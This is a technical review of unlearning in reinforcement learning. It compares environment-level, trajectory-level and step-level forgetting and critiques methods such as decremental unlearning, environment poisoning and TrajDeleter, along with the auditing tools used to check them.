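# Unlearning in reinforcement learning at the level of environments, trajectories and steps

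## What it means for a trained agent to forget, and at what level

Reinforcement unlearning removes something from an agent that learned by trial, error and reward, such as a place the agent trained in, one user's recorded sessions, or a habit like driving too fast. Requests for removal come from privacy law (the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to erasure of their personal data), copyright claims, the discovery that somebody tampered with the training data, and worries about safety. The field is young, and Ye, Zhu and colleagues introduced the idea only in 2023, in *Reinforcement Unlearning*. *Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2026) still named that paper as the only relevant earlier work, although *TRAJDELETER* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2024) had already presented a method for forgetting single recorded trajectories.

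### Learning by reward in a five-cell grid

At each moment, an agent's environment is in some state, and the agent picks an action. A transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state, and a reward function returns a number, the reward. One round of this (state, action, reward, next state) is a step. A sequence of steps is a trajectory, or an episode if it runs from start to end. The agent's policy, usually a neural network, gives the probability of each action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

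Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, has an example small enough to follow by hand. Five cells stand in a column. The top and bottom cells end the episode. In the three cells between them, s1, s2 and s3 from the top down, the agent can move up or down. Entering the bottom cell pays 1, and every other move pays 0. Obviously the agent should go down. But in s1 no move pays anything at once, so the agent needs an estimate of what comes later, and the Q-function supplies it:

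Q(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | start in s, take action a, then follow the policy ]

Here E is the average over chance; r₀, r₁, r₂ are the rewards in order; and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9 and the best policy, moving down is worth 1 in s3, 0.9 in s2 and 0.81 in s1.

The value of a state, V(s), is the average of Q over the actions that the policy would take. The advantage of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s). In s2 the best policy has a value of 0.9, while moving up and then following the best policy is worth 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73. Moving up therefore has an advantage of about −0.17.

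Q-learning algorithms estimate Q and take the action with the highest estimate. After every step, they move the estimate for that step towards the reward plus γ times the best estimate in the next state. Policy-gradient algorithms change the policy directly, raising or lowering an action's probability according to the sign of its advantage and in proportion to its size. Both Q and the advantage can be used for forgetting, because lowering an action's Q or giving it a negative advantage makes the agent choose it less often.

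Agents also differ in where their data come from. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes online training as a loop in which the agent acts with its latest policy, learns from the result and acts again. Many online agents also keep old experience in a buffer and reuse it. In offline training, the agent learns only from a fixed set of trajectories recorded from another, possibly unknown, policy, and it does not interact with the environment until deployment. Gong and colleagues give the example of a hospital, which may have years of records but can hardly let a half-trained agent try treatments on patients.

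### Matching a retrained agent, or stopping a behaviour

In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) define machine unlearning in the strict sense in terms of training data. The training set D is divided into a precisely specified forget set F and a retain set, which is everything else. Because training involves chance, the same data yields a probability distribution over models. Unlearning is exact if the updated model follows the same distribution as the retraining reference, a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone. It is approximate if the two distributions are within a stated tolerance of each other, under a stated measure of distance.

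The other goal is to make the agent stop a particular behaviour, regardless of which data taught it, and otherwise act as before. This doesn't require specifying a forget set, and unlearning succeeds when the behaviour no longer occurs.

The grid shows how much these goals can differ. Murphy traces Q-learning through several episodes, starting with every estimate at 0 and fully replacing the old estimate at each update. Episode 1 ends with a lucky move from s3 into the goal, so the estimate for moving down in s3 becomes 1. Episode 2 raises the estimate for s2 to 0.9, and episode 3 raises the one for s1 to 0.81. If someone asks to delete episode 1, retraining on the remaining episodes in order produces each of these values one episode later. The estimate for moving down in s1 is still 0 after episode 3 but reaches 0.81 after episode 4, when all three estimates for moving down are the same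 as before the deletion. An agent that matches the retraining reference therefore still walks to the goal. If the person who made the request wanted the agent to stop entering the bottom cell, the deletion has achieved nothing, because the agent also learns to go there from the other episodes.

Work on language models has found the same gap. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out that a developer can remove a phone number from the training data, retrain, and still get a model that produces the number from its general knowledge of phone numbers. Conversely, Yoon and colleagues imagine a model trained on a mathematical reasoning dataset that its developer had no right to use. The model can refuse every problem in the dataset and still keep the skill it gained there, which a model retrained without that dataset might lack.

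Yoon and colleagues conclude that only the data-based goal should be called "unlearning". They do not object to stopping behaviours, but they argue that a method can score well for withholding answers while the shared name implies a guarantee about data that nobody has tested. They would accept "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning" as labels if each had its own guarantee and baseline. They seem right about evidence, whatever one thinks of the vocabulary, but research on reinforcement learning has not adopted their rule. Ye and colleagues, for instance, define forgetting an environment as performing worse in it, and acknowledge that this may depart from the retraining standard. Readers therefore have to check each paper's definition and test to learn which goal it pursues. For some targets, only the behavioural goal makes much sense. For example, an online agent that earns reward for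 arriving early may well rediscover speeding when it trains again, even if every speeding step has been deleted from its history.

### Why sequences make deletion hard

Deletion is easy in a multi-armed bandit, a decision problem with several options ("arms") whose average payoffs are unknown. It has no states, so one choice does not affect the next. *Unlearning Offline Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies the deletion of individual records in this setting. Its learner keeps a count and an average payoff for each arm, subtracts a penalty from arms with few records, and picks the arm with the highest score. To delete a record exactly, the learner removes it from that arm's count and average and chooses again. The outcome is identical to retraining without the record, and the other arms' statistics don't need to change.

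Standard unlearning methods assume that training examples are independent of one another. In reinforcement learning, as Ye and colleagues stress, samples depend on one another in time, because the state that ends one step begins the next. If one step is removed from the middle of a trajectory, the next step starts from a state that the agent reached by no recorded action.

*Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) quantifies this kind of dependence for a language-model agent, a program that accumulates notes, summaries and plans as it works through a long task. If the agent first met the unwanted item at step τ of T, everything before τ is clean. Everything after it counts as tainted unless its influence can be traced token by token, and exact forgetting requires recomputing at least T − τ + 1 steps. In the experiments, deleting the item from the agent's memory left leakage unchanged. The bound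 does not carry over directly to a trained policy, because the information here is in the agent's working state rather than in trained weights. But the reason for the bound, that the earlier step has already influenced later ones, does carry over.

Online training adds a further difficulty, because the policy helps to decide which data exist. The probability of a trajectory τ, in the form that Levine and colleagues give, is

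p(τ) = d₀(s₀) × ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

where d₀ is the distribution of starting states, π the policy and T the transition rule. The policy appears once for every step. The replay of the grid above quietly ignored this, since it kept the later episodes fixed. A real online agent without episode 1 would have begun episode 2 with an estimate of 0 for moving down in s3, might have gone up instead, and would have left a different record behind. The data of the true retrained agent are therefore data that nobody ever collected.

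Nguyen-Tang and Arora deal with this by comparing probability distributions instead of single runs. In their setting, each episode belongs to one user. Unlearning is exact if the result has the same distribution as it would if a fixed dummy user had taken the deleted user's place from the start. Their learner stores running totals of visits, transitions and rewards, with random noise added. After a deletion, a random test determines whether the learner can keep the noisy totals or must retrain from a later episode onwards. Offline training avoids this problem because the dataset is fixed, so "the same data without these trajectories" is well defined, even if retraining on it takes a lot of compute.

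Q-learning also spreads values between states. It is a bootstrapping method, meaning that it updates each estimate using other estimates, so a reward at the goal eventually affects the estimates for cells far from it. Suppose that after episode 4 in the grid, we try to make the agent forget the final move by setting the estimate for moving down in s3 to −1. The agent no longer enters the bottom cell. In s3 it now prefers to move up (0.81), but in s2 it still prefers to move down (0.9), because that estimate dates from when s3 led to a reward. Without further training, it will move back and forth between the two cells forever. The edit stopped the behaviour but didn't correct the estimates that depended on it. Using a neural network adds to the problem because all states share the same weights, so a change meant for one state can change the agent's actions in others. Losing behaviour that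 the agent should have kept is called over-unlearning.

### The levels

The forget target is whatever the agent should no longer know or do, and granularity is the size of the unit in which it comes. The literature contains, roughly, these sizes:

- An environment is a whole task with its own states, actions, transition rule and rewards. In a recommendation system, one user's tastes and history can count as an environment.
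- A trajectory is one recorded or sampled sequence of steps, such as one patient's course of treatment. The agent should behave as though it had never learned from that sequence, or should stop reproducing it.
- A state is a single situation, and an observation variable is one of the inputs through which the agent perceives its situation, such as one sensor reading. The agent should lose what it learned about that situation, or stop relying on that input.
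- At the level of the step, the target is whatever the agent does wherever a step property holds, meaning a yes-or-no test on the current state and action, such as "speed is above the limit". Excessive speed can turn up in any environment and on any trajectory, which makes it the natural candidate for this level.

### Request, update and check

The level of unlearning, whether environment, trajectory or step, applies separately to the request, the update and the evaluation. The request names what to forget. The update uses a learning signal, which may be one number for a whole trajectory or a separate number for every step. The evaluation may measure a total over an environment, a verdict on each trajectory or a count of single steps. None of the works cited here makes this distinction, but it helps in reading them because the three levels need not match.

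Gong and colleagues use different units at different stages of unlearning. They start with a request to forget whole trajectories, and their formal goal is an agent that behaves as if it had trained without them. Their update, however, lowers the Q-values of individual states and actions in those trajectories, because they consider a trajectory forgotten when the agent does badly in its states. They then check whether each trajectory as a whole has been forgotten. By this stage, the goal has also changed from matching a retrained agent to degrading a behaviour.

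The same kind of unlearning request can lead to updates at different levels. A language model trained by reinforcement learning treats each token, a word or piece of a word, as an action, so a response is a trajectory and a token is a step. According to *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026), earlier unlearning methods based on reinforcement learning give one reward to the entire response, which pushes every token the same way, including the harmless ones. The paper proposes computing a reward for each token, so that the update can target the tokens that carry the unwanted association.

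In *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents* (2026), the unlearning request and the check both apply to a whole trajectory. The agent must stop reproducing a given sequence of actions and still complete the task. An exact-match test is not enough to check this, because an agent that changes one action out of fifty would pass despite having forgotten very little of the sequence. The test should be used alongside a measure of similarity between whole trajectories.

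A mismatch between the request and the check is most harmful when the check is coarser. Suppose a simulated car drives for 1,000 steps and speeds in 20 of them, and the request is to forget speeding. After the update, the total reward per episode falls. The car may now keep to the limit and arrive later, or it may still speed in the same 20 steps and handle bends less well. Because either change could lower the total reward, an evaluator would have to count the steps above the limit and compare the car's actions in the other 980 situations with its actions before the update.

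## Forgetting a whole environment

Ye and colleagues equate forgetting an environment with performing worse in it, so their goal is a fall in reward. The evaluator of the speeding car, by contrast, could learn very little from a fall in total reward. Ye and colleagues appeal to the everyday experience that people find things quickly in a place they know well but not in one they have forgotten. One of their examples is a navigation agent that trains on street photographs and, in the process, learns where the restricted areas are. Only the agent's developer holds the training samples, so the owner of such an environment can't point to particular ones and has to ask for the whole environment to be forgotten.

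### A loss with two terms

The agent has trained in several environments that share the same kinds of states and actions but differ in their transition rules and rewards. Let Q(s) be the list of the old agent's Q-values in state s, one for each action, and Q′(s) the new agent's list. The symbol ‖ ‖∞ stands for the largest absolute value in a list. Unlearning minimises the loss

L = E[ ‖Q′(s)‖∞ , for s in the forgotten environment ] + E[ ‖Q′(s) − Q(s)‖∞ , for s in the other environments ]

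The forgetting term, on the left, shrinks the Q-values in the environment to be forgotten. Suppose the four possible moves in some cell have values of 8, 5, 3 and 2. At first the term depends only on the 8, so training lowers that value until it reaches 5, then lowers both until they reach 3, and so on until all four are close to 0. The agent then has no reason to prefer any move, which fits the authors' expectation that behaviour in a forgotten environment should look random. Their stated aim of minimising the reward there is stronger, because an agent that did so would deliberately avoid its destination. On the usual reading of the symbol, this loss only makes the agent indifferent between moves.

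The retention term, on the right, penalises any change to the Q-values in other environments. Computing it over all their states would take too long, so it uses a uniform sample of them.

Splitting the states in this way works only if the agent can tell from its input which environment it is in. In the grid-world experiments, the input is a list of ten numbers describing relevant features of the environment. If two environments produce the same ten numbers, the forgetting term pulls the Q-values towards 0 while the retention term keeps them where they are. The authors argue mathematically that each term converges, and acknowledge that their speeds may differ. But both terms act on the same weights, so this argument is not enough to determine how much the agent ends up forgetting and retaining.

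### Two methods and the access they need

In the decremental method, the agent first wanders through the environment for a fixed number of steps, choosing each of the four moves with a probability of 1/4, and records what happens. The authors don't use the trained policy for this, because it would reach the destination quickly and leave too few samples. They then fine-tune the agent on the recorded steps with the loss above. (An appendix adapts the loss to a single trajectory within one environment.)

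The poisoning method changes the environment and lets the agent learn from it in the ordinary way. When the agent takes an action, it observes a false next state in place of the real one. In a grid, this can amount to adding fake obstacles or moving the destination. The agent trains in the altered environment, the developer measures how its policy has changed, and a second learning algorithm uses the result to choose the next alteration. The cycle repeats for a set number of rounds. The second algorithm is a reinforcement learner too, with the reward

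R = λ₁ × (difference between the agent's current and updated policies in the forgotten environment) + λ₂ × (reward earned in sampled states elsewhere)

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance. The λ₁ part pays for any change in the policy, whether or not the agent gets worse. The damage has to come from the false transitions, which teach the agent habits that fail in the real environment.

Both methods need renewed access to the environment that the agent should forget. If the owner has already closed it, the developer can use stored samples instead, if they are labelled by environment. This is awkward for a privacy request, since the developer must keep using the data that somebody has asked to have removed. Both methods also need sample states from the other environments. Poisoning requires control over the transition rule as well, which is easy in a simulator but rarely possible on a public road,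 although the paper suggests that editing recorded samples could have the same effect.

Ye and colleagues advise against the simpler approach of reversing the sign of every reward in the environment and continuing to train, because it could disrupt what the agent has learned in other environments.

### Results in grids, homes and aircraft

In the grid world, an agent moves up, down, left or right towards a destination, around randomly placed obstacles. The agent trains in 20 such grids with a deep Q-network (DQN), a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, and then unlearns one of them. Each result is an average over 100 runs. After decremental unlearning, the agent needed 55.8 steps in the forgotten grid instead of 19.34, and its reward there fell from −44 to −273.5. Poisoning had a similar effect. Both methods also worked in a simulated household and in a 3D maze, where the agent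 sees images. The gap in performance before and after unlearning widened as the grid grew from 5 × 5 to 15 × 15, which makes sense because an agent that moves at random takes longer to reach its destination in a larger grid.

Performance in most of the other grids barely changed. In Environments 18 and 19, however, the decremental method changed the agent's steps and rewards, while poisoning had almost no effect on either. The paper interprets this as over-unlearning and suggests two causes: the environments share features, and the retention term takes effect late, after the forgetting term has already changed the policy somewhat. The effect is not visible in the mean reward over the retained grids, which stays between 25.075 and 25.175 throughout the paper's plot of forgetting against usefulness.

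They conclude that poisoning harms retained environments less, but the results of their film recommendation test, where each user is an environment, are less clear.

| | Accuracy, forgotten user | Reward, forgotten user | Accuracy, other users | Reward, other users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 92.07% | 41.42 | 91.52% | 39.90 |
| Decremental | 68.63% | 20.03 | 90.89% | 38.82 |
| Poisoning | 64.41% | 18.25 | 91.43% | 37.17 |

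Poisoning preserved the other users' accuracy better, but it cost them more reward.

The decremental and poisoning methods were both about ten times as fast as retraining from scratch. Unlearning one grid out of 20 took 18.80 seconds with the decremental method and 20.17 seconds with poisoning, compared with 198.62 seconds for retraining. Unlearning ten grids out of 100 took 64.83 and 73.56 seconds respectively, compared with 746.25 seconds for retraining.

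The most worrying result comes from a simulated aircraft that has to land without hitting obstacles. After unlearning, collisions tripled under both methods. The paper treats this as a warning about safety-critical uses. The increase follows directly from the paper's definition of forgetting, because the forgetting term applies to everything the agent does in the environment, including avoiding obstacles. A car that forgot a town in this sense would drive badly there, and nothing in the loss would stop it from speeding.

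### Why retraining barely changes performance

Ye and colleagues also retrained an agent from scratch without the unwanted environment. In all three of their main tasks, this agent did almost as well in the removed environment as the original agent had. It had learned in the other environments to go around obstacles and head for the destination quickly, and those rules work in any grid.

The retrained agent is correct by construction under the strict definition of unlearning, but it fails under the paper's definition, which is why the paper rejects retraining as a standard. The result also shows that the agent's success in that environment depended little on having trained there. If removing all of the environment's data barely lowers the reward, then nearly all of the drop from −44 to −273.5 must be general skill that the agent can no longer use in that environment. The two methods therefore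 remove far more than training there had contributed.

The authors had to change the training to get a retrained baseline that satisfies their definition. Their "non-transferable" version uses samples from every environment but reverses the sign of the loss for samples from the environment to be forgotten, which pushes the Q-values there away from the correct values. This agent performs badly in the forgotten environment, but only because it trained on data that it should never have seen.

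The results in unfamiliar environments make the definition look even stranger. The unlearned agents maintained their performance in five grids that were not used in training, yet they fail in the one they have "forgotten". In the everyday sense of forgetting, a forgotten place should be about as hard as a new one. Anyone who finds a grid where an otherwise capable agent wanders at random also has good reason to suspect that somebody asked for that grid to be forgotten.

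Li, Zhang and colleagues measured this problem in robot policies that learn by copying human demonstrations (*Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*, 2026). They removed 30 of 130 demonstrations, which had taught a robot arm to release a cup in the wrong place. They then tested whether the edited policy acted like a retrained one, and whether an auditor could still detect that it had trained on the 30. They also compared several retrained policies with one another to see how much difference to expect from chance alone. Gradient ascent, which trains a policy to do badly on the unwanted data, moved its behaviour away from that of the retrained policies, and at the largest dose the gap was 182% wider than before the edit. The policy's error on the removed demonstrations also rose well above that of a policy that had never seen them, which an auditor can read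 as a sign of editing. Another edit restored the robot's success to 18 trials out of 20, yet the auditor could identify the removed demonstrations as easily as before. Although the study removed demonstrations rather than environments, its results suggest that a drop in performance is weak evidence in either case that the influence of the data has gone.

Retraining also has problems as a standard. *Data Duplication* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that a DQN agent retrained without an environment still did well in it, whereas an agent trained with DDPG, an algorithm designed for continuous actions, generalised less well. *When Unlearning Fails* (2026) describes a group of agents that share a policy and use it to collect new data. If a request covers every trajectory from one task, retraining on the remaining trajectories may bring back some of that task's influence, because the task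 had already shaped the policy that collected them.

Ye and colleagues are right that what counts as forgetting depends on the application. A drop in reward is enough for an owner who wants an agent to stop working well on their premises, but an owner who wants their data out of the agent can't tell from it whether the data's influence has gone. The recommendation test has the same gap. Its results include no recommender trained without the departing user's data, so it is unclear whether 68.63% is what a user new to the recommender would get or something worse.

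### Inferring the environment from behaviour

Besides measuring reward, Ye and colleagues test how much of an environment an outsider could reconstruct by watching the agent, which they call environment inference. The outsider knows the possible states, actions and rewards and can observe the policy, but doesn't know the transition rule, which in a grid includes the positions of the obstacles.

The reconstruction uses a genetic algorithm. It starts with a set of random transition rules and scores each one by how closely the best policy under that rule matches the agent's policy. It then combines the best-scoring rules, makes small random changes and repeats the process, keeping the best rule at the end. For a 5 × 5 grid, the algorithm recovered about 50% of the layout before decremental unlearning (12 places differed from the real grid) and 20% afterwards (20 places differed).

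The paper calls this clear evidence of success. The result does show that the agent's behaviour reveals less than it did before. But an agent can reveal an environment's layout without remembering it. The retrained agent, which had never seen the grid, also steers around the obstacles, and an observer could presumably work out where they are from its path. The test detects competence, whatever its source, so it has the same weakness as the reward measure. A comparison with the retrained agent would help to separate memory of the environment from general competence.

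An outsider who knew that the agent had unlearned the grid might also try to reconstruct it from the agent's bad choices. According to the paper, randomness in the agent's actions would hide the pattern, and poisoning also distorts the transitions. This seems plausible for an agent that moves entirely at random, but the paper doesn't test it.

### Spillover between similar environments

If two environments look alike to the agent, forgetting one is likely to damage its performance in the other. *Data Duplication* measures this damage. In one experiment, a DQN agent trained in a set of grids, two of them nearly identical, and then unlearned one of those two. The figures are average rewards.

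| | Forgotten grid | Its near-copy | Other retained grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 53.42 | 53.55 | 53.91 |
| Decremental | 43.62 | 47.55 | 53.66 |
| Poisoning | 42.14 | 48.67 | 53.51 |

With the decremental method, the near-copy lost 6.00 points of reward, about 61% of the 9.80 points lost in the forgotten grid. With poisoning, the figure was about 43%. The other grids lost less than half a point on average, so an evaluator who looked only at them would have missed the problem. When the second grid was an exact copy, its reward fell to about 42 with either method, almost as low as in the forgotten grid. No method can avoid this, because an agent that receives the same inputs in both grids has to behave the same way in both.

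Reward in a new test grid also fell, from 48.35 to 43.16 with the decremental method and to 45.32 with poisoning. Unlearning may not have caused all of this drop, since an agent retrained from scratch scored 44.13. Even so, the result is less reassuring than the earlier finding that performance in unfamiliar grids held up.

Spillover matters most where environments resemble one another. Two people with similar tastes are similar environments to a recommender, so forgetting one may worsen the other's suggestions. People can also abuse deletion requests to damage an agent's performance in other people's environments.

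### Continuous tasks and changing physics

All the tasks in *Reinforcement Unlearning* have a small number of discrete actions. Ye and colleagues say their methods would also work with continuous states and actions, because a developer could combine the methods with any suitable learning algorithm. They tried DDPG and PPO in the grid world, where both did worse than DQN.

Extending the methods to continuous actions is probably harder than the paper suggests. The loss uses the largest Q-value in a state, which is trivial to find among four moves but requires a search or an approximation when the action is a steering angle or a set of joint forces. Random exploration eventually reaches most of a grid, but a legged robot that applies random forces to its joints is likely to fall over within seconds, so its samples would cover little of what the trained agent does.

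*ADE* (He and Zhang, 2026), the closest follow-up in continuous control, removes an environment from a different part of the agent, its world model. This is a network that learns to predict the next state and reward so that the agent can plan or practise inside it. The models learned to simulate three robots, each from a million steps under normal physics plus 100,000 steps with either a tenth of the normal friction or double the body mass. The altered physics is an environment in Ye and colleagues' sense, with the same states and actions but a different transition rule. The goal is to remove this environment and keep the normal one.

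Their method needs no further training. During the original training, the developer stores running totals for certain layers of the network. To remove some data, the developer passes it through the network, subtracts its share from the totals and calculates new weights with a formula. The bandit learner described earlier similarly subtracts a record from an arm's average. Because the network has a memory, an unwanted step also affects the steps that follow. The method therefore treats everything from that step to the end of the episode as affected and recalculates it with the corrected weights.

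He and Zhang compare the result with an "oracle", a model trained only on the normal data. One of their scores compares how well the model controls the robot under altered and normal physics, and a higher score means the model has moved towards normal physics. For a running robot called HalfCheetah with double mass, the score rose from 0.05 to 0.85, against 0.86 for the oracle. For a one-legged robot called Hopper, it rose from −0.06 to only 0.33, against 0.60 for the oracle. In a newer type of world model, which they tested with a single training run, the Hopper score rose from −0.17 to 0, against 0.46. They also tried gradient ascent on HalfCheetah with double mass, which reduced the resulting policy's average return under normal physics from 33.32 to 15.24, although the outcome varied widely between runs.

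Retraining works as a standard here because a world model retrained only on data with normal friction does not learn the effect of low friction. A retrained policy, however, does well in a grid it has never seen, because rules such as "go around obstacles" carry over from other grids. How well retraining tests for environment forgetting depends on whether the agent could have learned the same thing from other environments.

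*Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) deals with an environment that no longer exists because gravity has changed or the robot's motors have worn out. The agent monitors its prediction errors and, when they jump, discards old experience from its buffer and lets the model adapt to new data. It recovers faster than by simply continuing to train, and it avoids the second collapse caused by restarting with a fresh model. This helps only when the change is severe enough to make the old data useless. Forgetting here is meant to improve performance in the current environment. The experiment measures how quickly the agent recovers, so it doesn't test whether the weights still encode the old physics.

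*VLA-Forget* (2026) targets objects and behaviors rather than environments. It works on robot policies that turn camera images and written instructions into arm movements. A request to forget names a sensitive object, an unsafe way of using something, or a wrong response to an instruction. Any of these can appear in many environments, and the knowledge behind them is spread through the network. Editing only the vision component may hide the trigger but leave the tendency to act intact, so the method edits the vision, language and action components together.

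## Forgetting recorded trajectories in offline reinforcement learning

An offline agent learns from a fixed set of trajectories, so a contributor can specify which ones to delete without having to describe an unwanted behaviour or define an environment. For example, a patient can ask a hospital to delete the record of one course of treatment, which is already a single trajectory of measurements, doses and outcomes.

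Methods for forgetting an environment are poorly suited to offline reinforcement learning because they collect new samples or alter the transition rule, and an offline developer usually can't do either. Many agents also train in only one environment, so forgetting all of it would leave them with nothing they had learned. A request could target individual steps in a trajectory, but a patient who withdraws from a dataset has little reason to leave some of their visits in it.

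### Forgetting first, repairing afterwards

TrajDeleter, the method of Gong and colleagues, aims to make the agent do badly in the states of the forgotten trajectories. It starts from the trained policy and its Q-function Q, and produces a new policy π′ with its own Q-function Q′. The first phase, "forgetting", maximises

E[ Q′(s, π′(s)) , for s in the retained trajectories ] − λ × E[ Q′(s, π′(s)) , for s in the forgotten trajectories ]

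where π′(s) is the action that the new policy takes in state s, and λ sets the weight of forgetting (1 in the main experiments). Each update works out the advantage of every action in a batch of trajectories from both sets. In a retained state, actions with a positive advantage become more likely. In a forgotten state the sign flips, so better-than-average actions become less likely and worse-than-average ones more likely. Meanwhile the method keeps refitting Q′ to the rewards in the whole dataset, so the developer goes on training with the unwanted records until this phase ends.

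TrajDeleter's first phase teaches the agent to choose bad actions. This is harsher than the loss that Ye and colleagues used for environments, which only left the agent indifferent between actions. Taken literally, this means a hospital using TrajDeleter would first train its agent to mistreat anyone who resembles the patient who withdrew.

The two terms pull in opposite directions on the same network, which can make training unstable. The retained term also pushes values up, which is different from leaving them as they were. The second phase, "convergence training", therefore uses only the retained trajectories and minimises

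E[ |Q′(s, a) − Q(s, a)| , for (s, a) in the retained trajectories ]

with the original Q held fixed as the target. The policy then follows the corrected values.

A theorem for this phase states that if the dataset covers the states that any policy would visit, training brings Q′ close to the optimal Q-function, up to an error term. This guarantee concerns performance and doesn't limit how much of the deleted data stays in the agent. If anything, it suggests the agent would not forget, because an agent with optimal values in every state would also act well in the states it was meant to forget.

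### Results with six algorithms and three robots

The experiments use three simulated robots that earn reward for moving forward quickly: the one-legged Hopper, the running Half-Cheetah and the two-legged Walker2D. In these continuous-control tasks, the agent receives 11 or 17 numbers describing the robot's joints and speeds, and returns 3 or 6 joint torques, depending on the robot. Each dataset has about two million steps and mixes expert with less skilled movement. Gong and colleagues trained agents with six offline algorithms (BEAR, BCQ, CQL, IQL, PLAS-P and TD3PlusBC) and removed either 1% or 5% of each dataset from them, giving 36 combinations of robot, algorithm and removal rate. TrajDeleter ran for 8,000 forgetting steps and 2,000 convergence steps, compared with a million steps for retraining.

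They compared it with two simpler methods. Fine-tuning continues training on the retained data alone. The random-reward method replaces the rewards in the forget set with random numbers and then continues training. The table gives the percentage of forgotten trajectories that their auditing tool, TrajAuditor, still classified as training data, averaged over the six algorithms and two deletion sizes.

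| | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 2.7% | 0.6% | 1.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 73.8% | 49.2% | 60.1% |
| Random reward | 51.6% | 27.7% | 33.2% |
| TrajDeleter | 7.4% | 0.5% | 9.5% |

Gong and colleagues report that TrajDeleter unlearned 94.8% of the target trajectories on average, although their figures for the three tasks (92.7%, 99.5% and 90.5%) average 94.2%. TrajDeleter took 3.2 to 3.4 minutes, about 1.5% of the 199 to 223 minutes needed for retraining. Fine-tuning was equally fast, so TrajDeleter's advantage over it is more effective forgetting.

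The agents also still worked. After a 1% deletion, the average return (the total reward per episode) was 3,384 in Hopper, 6,030 in Half-Cheetah and 3,702 in Walker2D, compared with 3,284, 5,706 and 3,702 for retrained agents. This is good for a developer but puzzling given the definition of forgetting. The forgotten and retained trajectories came from the same policies, and a running robot passes through much the same postures on every stride, so an agent that did badly in the forgotten states should stumble often. Perhaps the damage is confined to very small regions, or perhaps the values shift enough for the auditor to detect without changing the actions much. The paper measures returns, audit results and time, none of which shows how the agent acts in the forgotten states.

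Leaving out convergence training, the second phase, lowered the return in Hopper by about 1,300 points on average and by more than 2,200 in the worst case, BCQ. In Walker2D, the return fell by between 500 and 600. The auditor also recognised fewer of the retained trajectories, which suggests that the first phase had damaged them as well. In Half-Cheetah, however, the average return was slightly higher without convergence training, so the need for it depends on the task. The audit results for the forgotten trajectories hardly changed in any of the three tasks, so convergence training does not undo the forgetting. The number of forgetting steps affects these results far more. In Hopper, with a 5% deletion, the auditor still flagged 52.4% of the forget set after 4,000 steps, but only 7.9% after 8,000.

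A poisoning test shows TrajDeleter's clearest practical benefit. Gong and colleagues altered the actions in a small part of the dataset, which lowered returns by 37.0% in Hopper, 7.0% in Half-Cheetah and 18.8% in Walker2D. TrajDeleter restored the average return in each task to within 2% of that of agents trained on clean data. Because the poisoned trajectories had a visible effect on behaviour, no auditor is needed to measure whether that effect has gone. However, the test has no fine-tuning baseline, so some of the recovery may come from more training on clean data alone.

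### How TrajAuditor classifies a trajectory

Everything in the table depends on TrajAuditor. It builds on *ORL-AUDITOR* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which treats the cumulative rewards that an agent expects along a trajectory as a fingerprint of its training data. The earlier tool trains comparison agents from scratch. TrajAuditor saves 97.8% of the time by starting from the original agent, and Gong and colleagues describe the following steps:

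1. Fine-tune five copies of the original agent on the full dataset. These "shadow agents" have certainly trained on the trajectory in question.
2. Go through the trajectory's states and record the Q-value of the action that each shadow agent would take. The result is one list of values per agent. Adding slight noise to the states in four rounds produces 20 lists.
3. Average the lists, and measure how far each one lies from the average.
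4. Record the same list for the unlearned agent. If its distance from the average is a statistical outlier among the 20 distances, the trajectory counts as forgotten. Otherwise it counts as still present.

Gong and colleagues tested TrajAuditor on retrained agents, where they knew which trajectories had been left out. When it classified a trajectory as present, it was right 98.9% of the time, but it identified only 80.3% of the trajectories that were present. The baseline for a score of 94.8% "unlearned" is therefore about 20%, because TrajAuditor would have classified that share of the trajectories as forgotten before anyone tried to remove them.

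The weak cases all involve PLAS-P. With a 5% deletion, the auditor still flagged 47.5% of the forgotten trajectories in Hopper and 60.7% in Walker2D. The figure never exceeded 1.3% for the other five algorithms. Gong and colleagues attribute the PLAS-P results to the auditor, which has low recall for this algorithm in Hopper, and add in their conference slides that it may perform poorly where training is unstable. But low recall would make these percentages too low, because the auditor would miss trajectories that are present. It also rarely flags trajectories that are absent, since it flagged at most 4.3% of the deleted ones after full retraining with PLAS-P. And in Hopper, 47.5% is not far below the 56.3% that it flagged among the retained trajectories. It seems more likely that TrajDeleter failed here. The PLAS-P policy chooses a code, which a separately trained network turns into an action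 resembling the data, and that network may retain information about the deleted trajectories that the policy has lost. This can't be the whole explanation, since BCQ also relies on a network that imitates the data but shows no such problem.

I would expect a second difficulty to matter more.

TrajAuditor compares the same values that TrajDeleter changes. Once TrajDeleter's first phase has lowered the values along a trajectory, the agent's list of values will look like an outlier whether or not the agent still holds information from that trajectory. The results are consistent with this. With TD3PlusBC in Hopper, the auditor flagged 7.2% and 9.8% of the deleted trajectories in retrained agents but none after TrajDeleter, so the edited agents looked less familiar with the data than agents that had never seen it. The check on retrained agents shows that TrajAuditor can detect when a trajectory's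 information is absent, but not that it can distinguish absent information from hidden information. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that poor performance on a trajectory does not guarantee that the agent has forgotten it, and that their conclusions depend on the auditor. They also regard the legal standing of such approximate methods as uncertain, and consider retraining the closest match to data protection law.

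They had first tried a simpler test, comparing the Q-function's error on trajectories inside and outside the training data, because supervised models usually have a smaller error on their training examples. When the same policy had collected both groups, the average difference in Hopper was 0.0. When an expert policy had collected the excluded trajectories and a weaker policy had collected the others, the difference ranged from 37.9 to 150.8, depending on how much data they left out. The error therefore depended on which policy had collected a trajectory, and hardly at all on whether the agent had trained on it.

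### Three explanations for a lower score

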